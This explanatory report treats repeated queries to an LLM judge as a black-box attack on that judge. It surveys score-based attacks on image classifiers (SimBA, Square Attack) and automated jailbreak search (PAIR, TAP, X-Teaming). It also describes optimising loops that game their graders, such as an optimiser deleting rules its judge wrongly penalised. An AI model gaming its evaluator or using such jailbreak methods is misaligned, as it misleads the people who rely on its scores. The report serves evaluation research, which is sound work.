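# Repeated judge queries as a black-box attack on the judge

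## Judges, scores and black-box queries

Developers of AI systems often use one program to grade the work of another. The grader can be a test suite, a trained scoring model, or a large language model (LLM) that evaluates an output against written criteria. For example, one LLM drafts a report on a supplier's finances for a company, and a second LLM scores the draft from 1 to 10. The first model receives the score, then rewrites and resubmits the draft until it gets a 9. If the first draft gets a 6 and the fourteenth gets a 9, the company files the fourteenth.

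That 9 shows for certain only that the second model gave this text that score. The thirteen rewrites may have improved the report by correcting wrong figures and filling gaps. They may also have changed features that raise the score without helping anyone who has to rely on the report. Luck can also affect the result, because an LLM may give the same text a different score each time, so stopping at the first 9 will sometimes mean stopping on a lucky score. A 9 on the first draft would be less worrying, because no earlier scores would have shaped that draft.

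The first model in this case is the *proposer*, the system that produces the outputs. The second is the *judge*, the model or program that scores each output, or passes or fails it. A judge is also called a scorer or, if it only passes or fails outputs, a verifier. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) groups graders, critics, verifiers and reward models under one heading, which covers any use of an LLM to evaluate something by predefined rules, criteria or preferences. A judge can also be a program without an LLM, such as a suite of tests that passes or fails a piece of code.

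*True quality* is what the developers want the judge to measure, as careful humans or a fuller test would assess it. For the report, it might be the opinion of an accountant who checked every figure against the supplier's books. A *false positive* is a bad output that the judge passes or scores highly, such as a report that gets a 9 but that the accountant would send back. The loop seldom has access to true quality because, as Kim (2026) notes in passing in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, nobody would need to run the task if the right answer were already available.

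A *query* is one submission to the judge together with the answer it returns. The company's loop used fourteen queries. The *query budget* is the number of queries the proposer may make. The term is common in research on attacks against image classifiers. *OTI* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the attacker keeps adjusting an image until the attack succeeds or the budget runs out. The company could check whether its score of 9 means anything by giving the final draft to a *held-out judge*, a second judge or test whose answers never reach the proposer.

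### What the proposer sees

*Feedback* is whatever the proposer sees of the judge's answer. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) lists a result, an explanation of it, and suggestions for improvement as the three outputs of an LLM judge, and uses "feedback" only for the suggestions. The wider sense is useful because the proposer can only use what reaches it, and the surrounding software may pass on a single word even when the judge writes a page of reasoning and a score.

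The least feedback the proposer can use is a *verdict*, pass or fail. If the company had set the bar at 9 and returned only verdicts, the proposer would have seen thirteen fails and a pass, and couldn't have told a draft worth 5 from a draft worth 8. Verdicts are still enough to keep a loop going. Gu and colleagues describe self-improvement set-ups in which the judge returns only a yes or no on whether the output needs modification, and this determines whether another round begins. A judge that picks the better of two drafts also returns a verdict, on the pair.

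With a *score*, the proposer can also tell whether a change that did not pass raised or lowered the judge's rating. How much it learns depends on how finely the judge grades. On a whole-number scale from 1 to 10, many small changes leave the score unchanged. A longer scale may help less than its range suggests, because an LLM may use only some of the values. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), a judge tested on a scale of 0 to 100 returned only about twenty distinct values.

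A *critique* is a written comment, such as "the revenue figure in the second paragraph has no source". The proposer can learn from it where and how to change its output, which a number cannot show. In Kim's experiment, a model converts an image of a table into HTML code, and a judge compares the image with the code and returns a score from 0 to 100 and a list of errors. The model then receives the image, its previous code and the feedback, and writes a new version. If the judge lists no errors, the model instead gets a general instruction to improve its output, and still rewrites the code. A critique can also be wrong, and a proposer that follows it will then damage something that was right.

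### Access to the judge, and what counts as an adversarial example

Security researchers classify attacks on a machine-learning model by what the attacker knows about it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack in its taxonomy as one where the attacker has full knowledge of the system. An attacker who has the model's internal parameters (its weights) can calculate gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to the input would move the output fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals, but may be able to submit inputs and read the answers through the same interface as ordinary users. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, complained that papers used "black box" for quite different amounts of access, and *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay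 from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, classes query access as "gray box". For judges, *black-box access* means the ability to submit inputs and see answers without seeing weights or gradients. The report-writing model has this access, and may have more if its developers put the judge's scoring criteria into its instructions, or if proposer and judge are copies of one model, as in Kim's loop.

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has designed to make a model err. The best-known cases are photographs with changes too small for a person to notice, and NIST still describes adversarial examples as similar to the original input. Goodfellow, who says he coined the term, prefers a broader definition in which the input need not be an altered version of anything. In his view, what counts as an error depends on a standard of correct behaviour, which human perception only approximates. An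 input that fails to fool the model can still be an adversarial example, since otherwise it would make no sense to speak of a model's error rate on them. For a judge, the error is a false positive and the standard is true quality. Intent is harder to carry over to judges. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) holds that the important feature of an adversarial example is that an adversary supplied it, but a model that redrafts a report is not an adversary in the ordinary sense. The FAR.AI essay uses the term more loosely, noting that in practice the "adversary" may be a fairly stupid optimisation process.

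Black-box attacks also differ in what the model returns to the attacker. In a *score-based attack*, the attacker sees numerical scores and uses them to guide the search for an input that the model gets wrong. In a *decision-based attack*, the attacker sees only the final label or verdict. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) made this distinction early. It also separated both kinds from attacks that use gradients and from transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds a substitute model and hopes that inputs that fool it will also fool the target. A judge's scores and verdicts fit this scheme directly, but the scheme has no category for critiques because image classifiers don't produce them.

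### Measuring with a judge and steering by it

Suppose the judge in the report case has a single fault: it adds a point to any report with footnotes, whether or not the footnotes support anything. Suppose also that one ordinary draft in ten has footnotes. Someone who uses the judge once to find the average quality of a system's reports gets a result a tenth of a point too high. The error is small, and anyone who knows of the fault can subtract it. Two systems that use footnotes equally often will still be ranked in the right order.

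When the same judge scores drafts in the redrafting loop, sooner or later a rewrite adds footnotes, the score rises by a point, and the proposer keeps them. Every later draft then carries the whole error, which is ten times the average error that a check on ordinary drafts would have found. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) draws nearly the same distinction, noting that a biased evaluator gives a wrong number when used once but steers a loop in the wrong direction when it serves as the objective. In one of Wahi's loops, for reviewing contracts, a labelling bug counted correct warnings about missing tax clauses as mistakes, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from its instructions. The paper is a field report by a single engineer, mostly on small test suites, so it shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often.

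Goodfellow's account of why security differs from ordinary testing helps to explain the gap. Ordinary testing assumes that test inputs are independent of one another and come from the same source as the data the developers used to build the model. An attacker breaks the first assumption by sending a successful input repeatedly, and the second by choosing unusual inputs. A redrafting loop also breaks both, though less deliberately, because each draft depends on the scores of earlier drafts. The judge's accuracy on ordinary drafts therefore doesn't measure its accuracy on the drafts the loop produces.

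Kim observes that general agreement with a reference over many outputs may be enough for evaluation, whereas guiding improvement requires the judge to rank slightly different answers to the same task consistently. In an example from Landesberg, four answers to one question have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same top score, the choice is left to chance and the expected quality is about 0.74, whereas a perfect judge would pick the 0.90 answer. Over a whole collection of questions the same judge can still look good, because its scores, like the reference scores, are higher on easy questions and lower on hard ones. This weakness is separate from the footnote fault. It wastes the loop's queries because the judge gives no direction, whereas a consistent bias steers the loop in the wrong direction.

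Whether a judge measures or steers depends on how its answers are used, so the same judge can move from one role to the other without anyone deciding that it should. According to the FAR.AI essay, a tool that developers intend purely for evaluation still steers training to some degree if they use its results to abort a run or change its settings. A person who reads the score, adjusts the system and runs the evaluation again creates a feedback loop manually. A one-off final check should be hard to exploit, according to the essay, partly because the system under test gets no trial and error. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a paper from the company Hosho, uses a term from cybernetics, the study of control by feedback, and calls a judge whose reports somebody acts on a regulator. A thermostat is a familiar example. If its thermometer reads two degrees low,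 the room becomes two degrees too warm, in addition to the recorded temperature being wrong.

A system that can submit an output to a judge, receive a score, change the output and resubmit it has the same access as an attacker running a score-based attack on that judge, whether or not any harm is intended. If this search can reach outputs that the judge scores incorrectly, we should expect repeated queries to find false positives as well as real improvements.

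### Where such loops run

Li and colleagues describe *best-of-n sampling* as one of the simplest uses of a judge while a model is answering. The proposer writes n answers independently, the judge scores them all, and the software keeps the highest-scoring one. This is *selection*, meaning that the scores determine which answer is kept but don't affect what the proposer writes. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), which applies judges to a benchmark of visual puzzles, reports that developers increasingly use learned or LLM-based evaluators to choose among candidate answers.

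This report covers *self-refinement*, in which the proposer revises one output in response to feedback, often from a judge that is the same model under different instructions. Because earlier feedback changes what the proposer submits next, this is *adaptive search*, which more closely resembles an attacker's procedure. Loops differ in how much of the history the proposer keeps. Kim's table experiment runs for seven rounds, and each rewrite uses only the latest version and its feedback. A proposer that keeps the full record of scores has more information to use in its next revision.

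A *prompt optimiser* rewrites a set of instructions for another model, runs the model on a batch of test cases, and keeps the version that scores best. A false positive does more harm here than in a single report, since the company will use the winning instructions for every later task. Wahi's system adds a second judge, an LLM that reviews the text of each proposed edit and can send it back with objections up to three times. The optimiser keeps a record of those objections from one attempt to the next. Wahi designed it this way on purpose, but concedes that this is also how a retry loop can end up satisfying the grader instead of the task. The same kind of loop can occur on a larger scale in training. Li and colleagues describe LLM judges that supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where each score changes the proposer itself and not only its next draft.

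Coding agents, which are LLM systems that write and run software, query a judge whenever they rerun a project's tests. Each test returns a verdict, and the error messages serve as a critique. Li and colleagues cite an early related method, Self-Debugging, in which a model finds and repairs faults in its own code using feedback and its own explanations. A false positive here is a program that passes every test but fails on a case no test covers. An agent can often run the tests as many times as its time limit allows, and in many projects it can also read the test files, which gives it much more than black-box access.

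## How score-based attacks fool image classifiers

A coding agent that can read its own test files knows far more about its judge than a black-box attacker knows about an image classifier. Over the past decade, researchers have measured how many queries the attacker needs to fool the classifier, and the number has dropped from hundreds of thousands to a few dozen in easy cases.

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, for the amounts of red, green and blue. The attacker can raise or lower each number, or coordinate. Inception-v3, a widely used classifier, takes pictures with 268,203 coordinates (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017, *ZOO*). A classifier uses these numbers to compute a score for every available label, such as "dog" or "wolf", and outputs the label with the highest score.

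### The margin

*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) sets out the attacker's problem in its usual form. A classifier $f$ gives label $y$ the score $f_y(x)$ on picture $x$. The attacker starts from a clean picture $x_0$ that $f$ labels correctly and has a budget of $n$ queries to find a picture within distance $\epsilon$ of $x_0$ that $f$ labels differently.

The perturbation limit keeps the correct label the same. If no colour value in a photograph of a dog changes by more than a twentieth of its range, the result is still a photograph of a dog, and any other label is an error. Some papers limit the change to each colour value, and others limit the overall size of the change, so query counts from two papers are comparable only if the limits match.

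Since an unchanged label doesn't show how close an attempt came, attackers track the *margin loss*, which is the score of the true label minus the best score among the other labels:

$$L(x,y) = f_y(x) - \max_{t \neq y} f_t(x)$$

Suppose the clean picture scores 0.70 for "dog" and 0.20 for "wolf", its nearest rival, a margin of 0.50. An altered copy with scores of 0.60 and 0.25 still gets the label "dog", but its margin is 0.35, so the alteration helped the attacker. Once the margin falls below zero, another label has the highest score and the attack has succeeded. This attack is untargeted because any wrong label will do. A targeted attack is harder because it has to produce one particular wrong label.

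### Estimating a gradient from scores

The gradient of the margin is a list of slopes, one for each coordinate, that shows which way to push it. An attacker without the classifier's weights can't calculate the slopes but can still measure them. Chen and colleagues raise one coordinate by a small amount $h$ and query, lower it by $h$ and query again, and divide the difference between the two results by the distance between the two points:

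$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ is a change to coordinate $i$ alone. This *finite-difference estimator* needs two queries per coordinate, so one full gradient for Inception-v3 takes 536,406 queries, and an attack can need hundreds of steps. Chen and colleagues made the method practical by updating small batches of coordinates at a time and by searching first over a coarse pattern of 32 by 32 pixels, which they enlarged to cover the picture. They also pointed out that an attacker seldom needs accurate slopes, because knowing whether each slope is positive or negative is often enough.

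A cheaper method moves all the coordinates at once in a random direction. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, brought this approach to image attacks, and Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give a common version of the estimator:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{L(x + \mu u_i) - L(x)}{\mu}\, u_i$$

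Each $u_i$ is a random direction and $\mu$ is a small step size. The attacker tries $m$ directions, weights each one by how much it changed the margin, and takes the average. Any single direction gives a poor estimate of the gradient because it mixes helpful and harmful changes to thousands of coordinates, but the errors partly cancel in the average. The attacker then takes a small step against the estimated gradient, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats the process from the new image.

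With a fixed number of queries, testing more directions per estimate means taking fewer steps. Ilyas and colleagues found that their version, which tests each random direction both forwards and backwards, needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier methods based on gradient estimation.

### Random search

The second family of attacks does without slopes. In *random search*, the attacker proposes a change $\delta$, queries the classifier, and keeps the change only if the margin has fallen:

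$$x_{t+1} = \begin{cases} x_t + \delta & \text{if } L(x_t + \delta, y) < L(x_t, y) \\ x_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The attacker uses each query only to check whether the new score is lower than the old one. The next proposal starts from the best image so far, so small gains accumulate.

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimBA, an attack that fits in fewer than 20 lines of code. SimBA picks a direction at random from a fixed list and adds a small step in that direction to the image. If the classifier's probability for the true label doesn't fall, SimBA subtracts the step instead. If neither change lowers the probability, it drops the direction. The directions are at right angles to one another, so a later step cannot cancel an earlier one.

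SimBA works because most directions lower the true label's probability when they are either added to the image or subtracted from it. Guo and colleagues tested this on a photograph from ImageNet, the large photograph collection that most of these experiments use. One of the two lowered the probability for 73% of single-pixel changes and 98% of smooth patterns spread across the whole picture.

### A worked example with 100 coordinates

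Suppose the margin starts at 2.0 and the picture has only 100 coordinates. Under the perturbation limit, the attacker can push each coordinate once, either up or down. One direction lowers the margin by 0.03 and the other raises it by 0.03, but the attacker doesn't know which.

An attacker who sees scores can change the coordinates one at a time. The attacker pushes the first one up and queries the classifier. If the margin drops to 1.97, the attacker keeps the change. If it climbs to 2.03, the attacker pushes the coordinate down and queries again. Half of the first tries are right, so each coordinate takes about 1.5 queries on average, close to the 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update that Guo and colleagues measured on real classifiers. After 67 coordinates and about 100 queries, the margin has fallen by 2.01 and the label changes.

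Now suppose the attacker guesses all 100 pushes at once, without seeing any scores. If $k$ of the guesses are right and the other $100-k$ are wrong, the margin falls by $0.03 \times (2k - 100)$. At least 84 guesses must be right to bring the margin below zero. This is as likely as getting at least 84 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, which is about 1.3 in a trillion. At one new set of 100 guesses per second, the attacker would take about 24,000 years on average to succeed.

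Both attackers face the same classifier under the same limit and make the same kinds of change. One needs 100 queries and the other nearly a trillion only because the first sees a score after each change and uses it to choose the next.

Gradient estimation does about as well as random search here. With 100 random directions, the estimator gets the sign of each slope right about 84% of the time. A single step that moves every coordinate as far as allowed in its estimated direction therefore has roughly an even chance of fooling the classifier, again after about 100 queries.

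The example is simpler than a real attack because its coordinates all matter equally, their effects add up, and the scores contain no noise. A real picture has far more coordinates, and their effects differ in size and depend on one another. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, another standard classifier, SimBA needed a median of 944 queries per ImageNet picture when it changed single pixels and 582 when it used smooth patterns. The smooth patterns were faster on most pictures but less reliable. In targeted attacks, they had not succeeded on about 2.5% of pictures after 60,000 queries, whereas single-pixel changes eventually worked on all of them.

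### Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) improves random search by choosing better proposals. The attack first covers the image with vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, that shift its colours by the full perturbation limit. It then repeatedly picks a square at a random position, pushes its colours to the limit, and keeps the change if the margin falls. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule.

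Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with at most 10,000 queries per picture. The attack could change each colour value by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The query counts include only successful attacks.

| Classifier | Failure rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16-BN | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |

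SignHunter came closest to Square Attack on average queries but needed 1.8 to 3 times as many. Square Attack did worse when the limit applied to the total length of the change instead. It failed on 7.1% of pictures for Inception v3 and averaged 1,100 queries on the rest.

The median of 1 for VGG-16-BN means that the opening stripes fooled the classifier on at least half of the pictures, before the attack had received any feedback. Some of the attack's efficiency therefore comes from its designers' knowledge of convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the picture and are sensitive to stripes and solid squares. A further experiment on ResNet-50 tested the attack without the features based on this knowledge, using scattered pixels in place of squares, a separate random sign for every change, and a random start instead of stripes. This version needed about five times as many queries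 on average (393 instead of 73), and the median rose from 11 to 132, but it still fooled the classifier on every picture using only scores and retries.

Random search can also succeed where gradients fail. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a handwritten-digit classifier that had been trained to resist attacks. The classifier still labeled 36.0% of digits correctly under a white-box attack that followed the true gradient from 100 different starting points. Under Square Attack, it labeled only 2.4% correctly, though under SignHunter, another black-box attack, it labeled 94.9% correctly. Training had made the classifier's gradients misleading over very small distances, but Square Attack's larger trial changes still showed which directions reduced the margin.

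The schedule for shrinking the squares was originally tuned by hand. Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021), in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, replaced it with a small neural network that sets the size of the next square from the number of queries so far and the recent share of successful proposals. They trained this network on one classifier to which they had full access, then used it to attack many others that they could only query. It improved on the hand-tuned schedules by up to 20%.

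Researchers still treat Square Attack as a standard test. Javeri and colleagues use it alongside three other attacks: Bandits, which estimates gradients and reuses information from earlier steps; SignHunter, which estimates only the signs of the gradient; and BruSLe, which alters a small number of pixels. Against an undefended classifier of small images, with a budget of 1,000 queries, Square Attack succeeded 99.4% of the time and took 112 queries on average when the limit on changes to the image applied to each coordinate. The other three succeeded 80% to 99% of the time, depending on the attack and the kind of limit.

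### When the attacker sees only the label

In the 100-coordinate example, an attacker who started from the clean picture and saw only labels would get the label "dog" after each of the first three pushes, whether or not the push was in the right direction. The attacker therefore couldn't tell which pushes to keep.

To get around this, a decision-based attack usually starts with a heavily altered picture that already gets a wrong label, then moves it towards the clean picture while keeping the label wrong, as Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) describe in *Random Logit Scaling*. Close to the boundary between two labels, a small change can flip the answer, so even a bare label helps to show which way to go. The attack ends when the difference between the picture and the clean one is within the limit.

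Ilyas and colleagues built a substitute score out of labels. They add random noise to the current picture many times, query each noisy copy, and count how often the classifier returns the label they want. A picture well inside the region for that label keeps it under most of the noise, while a picture near the edge often loses it. The share of copies that receive the label can therefore replace the missing score in a gradient estimate, but measuring each share takes a whole batch of queries.

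Ilyas and colleagues counted the queries needed for targeted attacks on Inception-v3 under three kinds of feedback, with the same perturbation limit. The median was 11,550 queries when the classifier returned all its scores, and 49,624 when it returned only its top label and that label's score. With the top label alone, the median was 2.7 million, more than 200 times the figure for full scores, and the success rate fell from 99.2% to 90%. The label-only test used 100 images, and the others used 1,000. They cite a commercial image service that charged about $2.40 per thousand queries. At that price, an attack with full scores would cost about $28 and one with labels alone about $6,500.

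Other comparisons find smaller gaps. Guo and colleagues list average query counts for untargeted attacks on ImageNet that range from 30,000 to 123,407 with labels only, and from 1,283 to 28,174 with scores. The best label-only method in their list needed only slightly more queries than the worst score-based one. Some of these figures come from other papers, and the sizes of the final changes differ, so the list is better evidence that label-only attacks need more queries than it is for any exact ratio. Later work also finds that they need more. Dashtbani and colleagues put the difference at dozens of queries with scores against thousands without, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) gives a figure of up to tens of thousands of very similar queries for decision-based (label-only) attacks. An attacker without scores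 can therefore still succeed, but usually needs many more queries.

### What the attacker can do without

None of these attacks needs the classifier's gradients, and in the digit experiment the attacker did better without them. The attacker doesn't need to know how the classifier works either. Guo and colleagues ran SimBA against Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service whose internals they couldn't see, and tried to remove the top three labels from each of 50 pictures. They succeeded on about 70% with 5,000 queries per picture, which cost $7.50 at the service's prices. Square Attack's stripes and squares rely on general knowledge about convolutional networks, but the attack also works on other designs. It fooled an undefended Vision Transformer, which doesn't pass filters over the picture in the same way, on 97.9% of pictures within 1,000 queries in Javeri and colleagues' tests.

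Random search is a general optimisation method that dates back to 1963. It keeps a change only if a number improves, and with a different number the same procedure could tune an engine. In an image attack, the intention to deceive comes from the person who chooses to lower the true label's margin and sets a limit that rules out honest ways of changing the answer. Guo and colleagues suggested that their method might suit any task where the target model returns a continuous score, such as speech recognition, but they did not test this.

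A score-based attack needs a score, repeated attempts, and possible changes to the input that can make the classifier err. The last requirement is not always met. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) includes a demonstration in which a diffusion model, a generator that builds its output in many small steps, pulled each altered sample back towards its original class at every step. When the attacker used eight queries per step to estimate the gradient, the attack fooled the classifier in only 10% of 100 runs. When the attacker instead used eight queries per step to search over the condition, the input that directs what the generator produces, the success rate was 49%.

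## What judge feedback does in automated jailbreak search

A *jailbreak* is a request that gets a language model to give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers search for jailbreaks to find weaknesses before other people exploit them. In the attacks on image classifiers, the model under attack also returned the scores. In automated jailbreak search, the model under attack returns only text, which has no margin to lower, so a second model reads each reply and scores how close it came to the forbidden answer.

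### The loop

The search has four parts. The *target* is the model the searcher wants to break. The *judge* scores the target's replies, and the *updater*, usually another LLM, revises the request. A *stopping rule* ends the search, normally when the judge gives a high enough score or the query budget runs out. Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *D-Judge*, describe a round of the search in roughly these terms, for a goal $G$ and a request $q_j$:

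$$a_j = T(q_j), \qquad (s_j, r_j) = J(a_j, G), \qquad q_{j+1} = U(q_j, a_j, s_j, r_j)$$

The target $T$ gives the reply $a_j$, and the judge $J$ returns a score $s_j$, sometimes with a written reason $r_j$. The updater $U$ reads the reply, the score and any reason, then writes the next request. The procedure resembles random search on images, except that an LLM proposes the changes. The updater and the target together are the proposer, because the judge scores what they jointly produce.

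Two systems from 2023, PAIR and TAP, set the pattern for later attacks. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey et al., 2023) introduced PAIR, which runs many short conversations in parallel. In each one, the updater reads the earlier replies and their scores before it tries again. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis et al., 2023) introduced TAP, in which the updater writes several variants of each request. TAP discards the variants that have drifted off the goal and carries the highest-scoring ones into the next round. Later attacks spread the search over the turns of a single conversation and use the judge's score to decide when to move to the next turn.

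### The judge as instrument

Nobody running such a search wants to fool the judge. The searcher chose the judge, can replace it, and is hurt by its mistakes, because a request that the judge wrongly scores as successful is useless against the target. Someone attacking an image classifier, by contrast, wants the model scoring their inputs to make a mistake.

The loop, however, has only the judge's answer to go on. Chao and colleagues state the problem as finding a request $P$ whose reply $R$ satisfies

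$$\text{JUDGE}(P, R) = 1$$

A reply that gives the forbidden answer meets this condition, and so does a harmless reply that the judge has scored wrongly. Both get the same score, and the search stops at whichever comes first.

Chao and colleagues chose their judge to limit false positives. They compared six candidates with the majority vote of three expert annotators on 100 pairs of requests and replies. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators most often, on 88% of the pairs, but it labeled as jailbreaks 16% of the pairs that the annotators had not. Llama Guard, an open model built for safety classification, made this error on only 7% of them. Chao and colleagues used it even though it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks, since they preferred to undercount. The choice also suits the search, because a missed jailbreak leads to some extra queries, whereas a false positive ends the search before it has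 found a jailbreak.

Mehrotra and colleagues measured how a lax judge affects TAP. With GPT-4 as the judge, TAP jailbroke GPT-4 Turbo on 84% of 50 requests, using 22.5 queries on average. When they replaced the judge with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the success rate fell to 4%, with an average of only 4.4 queries. The weaker judge kept labeling failed attempts as jailbreaks, and each false positive stopped the search. The search looked very successful by that judge's labels, but Mehrotra and colleagues found the failures by checking the results with GPT-4, which served as a held-out judge.

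The 84% had no such check, since GPT-4 had both guided the search and graded the outcome. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore also rated the replies by hand, without knowing which method had produced them. TAP's success rate was lower by their ratings than by GPT-4's on seven of the nine targets, including PaLM-2, where it was 70% rather than 98%. Averaged over the nine targets, the gap was about 12 percentage points for TAP and 5 for PAIR, which doesn't rank its requests by score. This would be expected if searches that rely more on the judge also collect more of its errors. But the human raters' standard differed somewhat from the judge's top mark, and 50 requests per target is a small sample, so the comparison is only suggestive.

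### Whether the feedback steers the search

Some early results suggest that the judge might matter only for recognising a success, and that the updater would do as well without scores. Chao and colleagues found that PAIR was most likely to succeed on the first or second query of a conversation, with diminishing returns after that, and the first query uses no feedback. Mehrotra and colleagues tried TAP with a judge that gave only pass or fail instead of a mark out of ten, and the success rate was 86% instead of 84%, a difference of one request. Under pass or fail, every request that has not yet succeeded has the same failing mark, so the choice of the "highest-scoring" ones is arbitrary. If the ranking had contributed much to TAP's success, the rate should have dropped.

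Gong and colleagues tested the question by interfering with the feedback: they placed a rewriter between the target and the searcher, so the searcher's judge saw a reworded version of each reply. They trained the rewriter to make replies look more harmful to a judge while keeping their meaning, and a separate model filtered out rewrites that changed the meaning. Human reviewers checked 100 rewrites and found that 90% of those the filter accepted gave the same amount of usable information as the original. When GPT-4o scored replies from 1 to 5, 68% of the rewrites both passed the filter and scored higher than the original, excluding replies that already had the top score.

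The main tests used X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack, against GPT-4o on 159 harmful requests. Gong and colleagues counted successes from GPT-4o's original replies, so a reply that only looked worse after rewriting did not count.

| Condition | Success without rewriting | Success with rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | 73.0% | 17.0% |
| Judge warned that replies may be reworded | 72.2% | 17.0% |
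| Search continues after a top score | 73.0% | 30.8% |
| Rewriter trained to lower scores instead | 73.0% | 34.8% |

X-Teaming normally ends when the judge gives its top score. A rewrite that raises a harmless reply to that score therefore ends the attack early, as GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors did in TAP's searches. Letting the search continue removes this effect, but about three quarters of the drop remained. That part must have another cause, most plausibly that the updater was revising requests based on misleading scores.

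Lowering the scores also made the attack less effective, even though a lower score cannot end a search too early. The average number of refinement steps rose from 7.56 to 10.44. Some of the lost effectiveness may come from real successes that the judge no longer detected, so the 34.8% may not reflect bad guidance alone.

Gong and colleagues warned the judge that someone might have reworded the replies and asked it to evaluate them more strictly, but it did no better than without the warning. The choice of judge made more difference. In a separate comparison on a four-point scale, rewriting cut X-Teaming's success from 51.6% to 6.4% when GPT-4o was the judge, but only from 65.2% to 34.8% when the newer GPT-5.4 was.

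These experiments are good causal evidence that the attack depends on what comes back to the searcher. They are weaker evidence that it depends on the score in particular, because the updater reads both the reply and the score, and the rewriter changed both. Changing the score while leaving the reply alone would isolate the score's effect. Gong and colleagues came closer to this in another test with X-Teaming, which ordinarily keeps revising a request until the reply scores higher than those from all earlier turns. They let a few turns pass without that improvement, leaving the judge's scores unchanged, and success fell as they allowed more such turns. However, this also gave the attack fewer revisions, which may explain part of the drop.

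Rewriting cut PAIR's success rate from 64% to 30% and TAP's from 80.2% to 36%. PAIR may need dozens of queries across its parallel conversations, but its successes tend to come early in a conversation, before misleading scores can affect the search much. False stops may therefore explain much of its drop.

### False positives among the replies a search finds

Published jailbreak success rates usually depend on a judge's verdict. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Menon and Cheng (2026) reran PAIR with a budget of 20 steps and defined success as a pass from the judge. They caution that their single judge's errors may bias the results. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that false positives directly inflate these rates.

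*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a preprint from March, compares judges' verdicts with human labels. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 harmful requests. They scored the replies with one judge, StrongREJECT, and had people label 6,642 of those it scored as harmful. They then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, so guessing would be right half the time.

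The researchers expected judges to perform poorly because developers usually validate them on ordinary replies, and an attack changes the replies in three ways. Adversarial requests can produce distorted text unlike anything in the validation set (attack shift). Target models differ in how they write (model shift). Some subjects are harder to judge than others, as subtle propaganda is harder than explicit violence (data shift). The effects were not simply additive. On replies to unaltered requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model.

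Moving the pass mark did not help much. The researchers computed the probability that a judge called JailJudge scores a random harmful reply above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. On Llama-3.1-8B this ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. The highest value was for GCG, which doesn't use a judge to guide its search, and the lowest was for a variant that does. This fits the idea that searching against a judge produces replies that judges cannot separate into harmful and harmless, though the evidence comes from one judge and one target model.

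The "close to chance" result applies only to replies that StrongREJECT had already passed, because the researchers labelled no others. This excluded the flat refusals that any judge gets right. The sample is still the relevant one for a search, because the loop keeps or stops on exactly the replies its judge has passed. The paper gives 1,437 of the labelled replies as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, which would make nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's passes false positives. The percentages printed beside those counts are reversed, but the researchers also report that labels became scarcer towards the harmful end of the scale, which supports the counts.

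The average of several judges' scores did not clearly match the human ratings, and on some requests nearly all the judges agreed and were still wrong.

False positives do most damage to attacks that draw many samples. Best-of-N, one of the five attacks, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and counts a success if the judge passes any of them. If a judge wrongly passes a share $f$ of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, then *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the chance of at least one false success in $K$ attempts as

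$$1 - (1 - f)^K$$

With an error rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false success is 63% after 100 attempts. This formula assumes that errors are independent, which real errors are not, and PAIR's results show how inaccurate it can be. At Llama Guard's measured error rate of 7%, PAIR's full budget of 90 queries should produce a false success on practically every request. Yet Chao and colleagues recorded no successes, true or false, on 100 requests to Claude 2. A plausible reason is that a judge almost never passes a plain refusal and makes most of its errors on replies that engage with the request without fulfilling it. A search that moves the target away from refusals would then produce more of the replies that the judge tends to misjudge.

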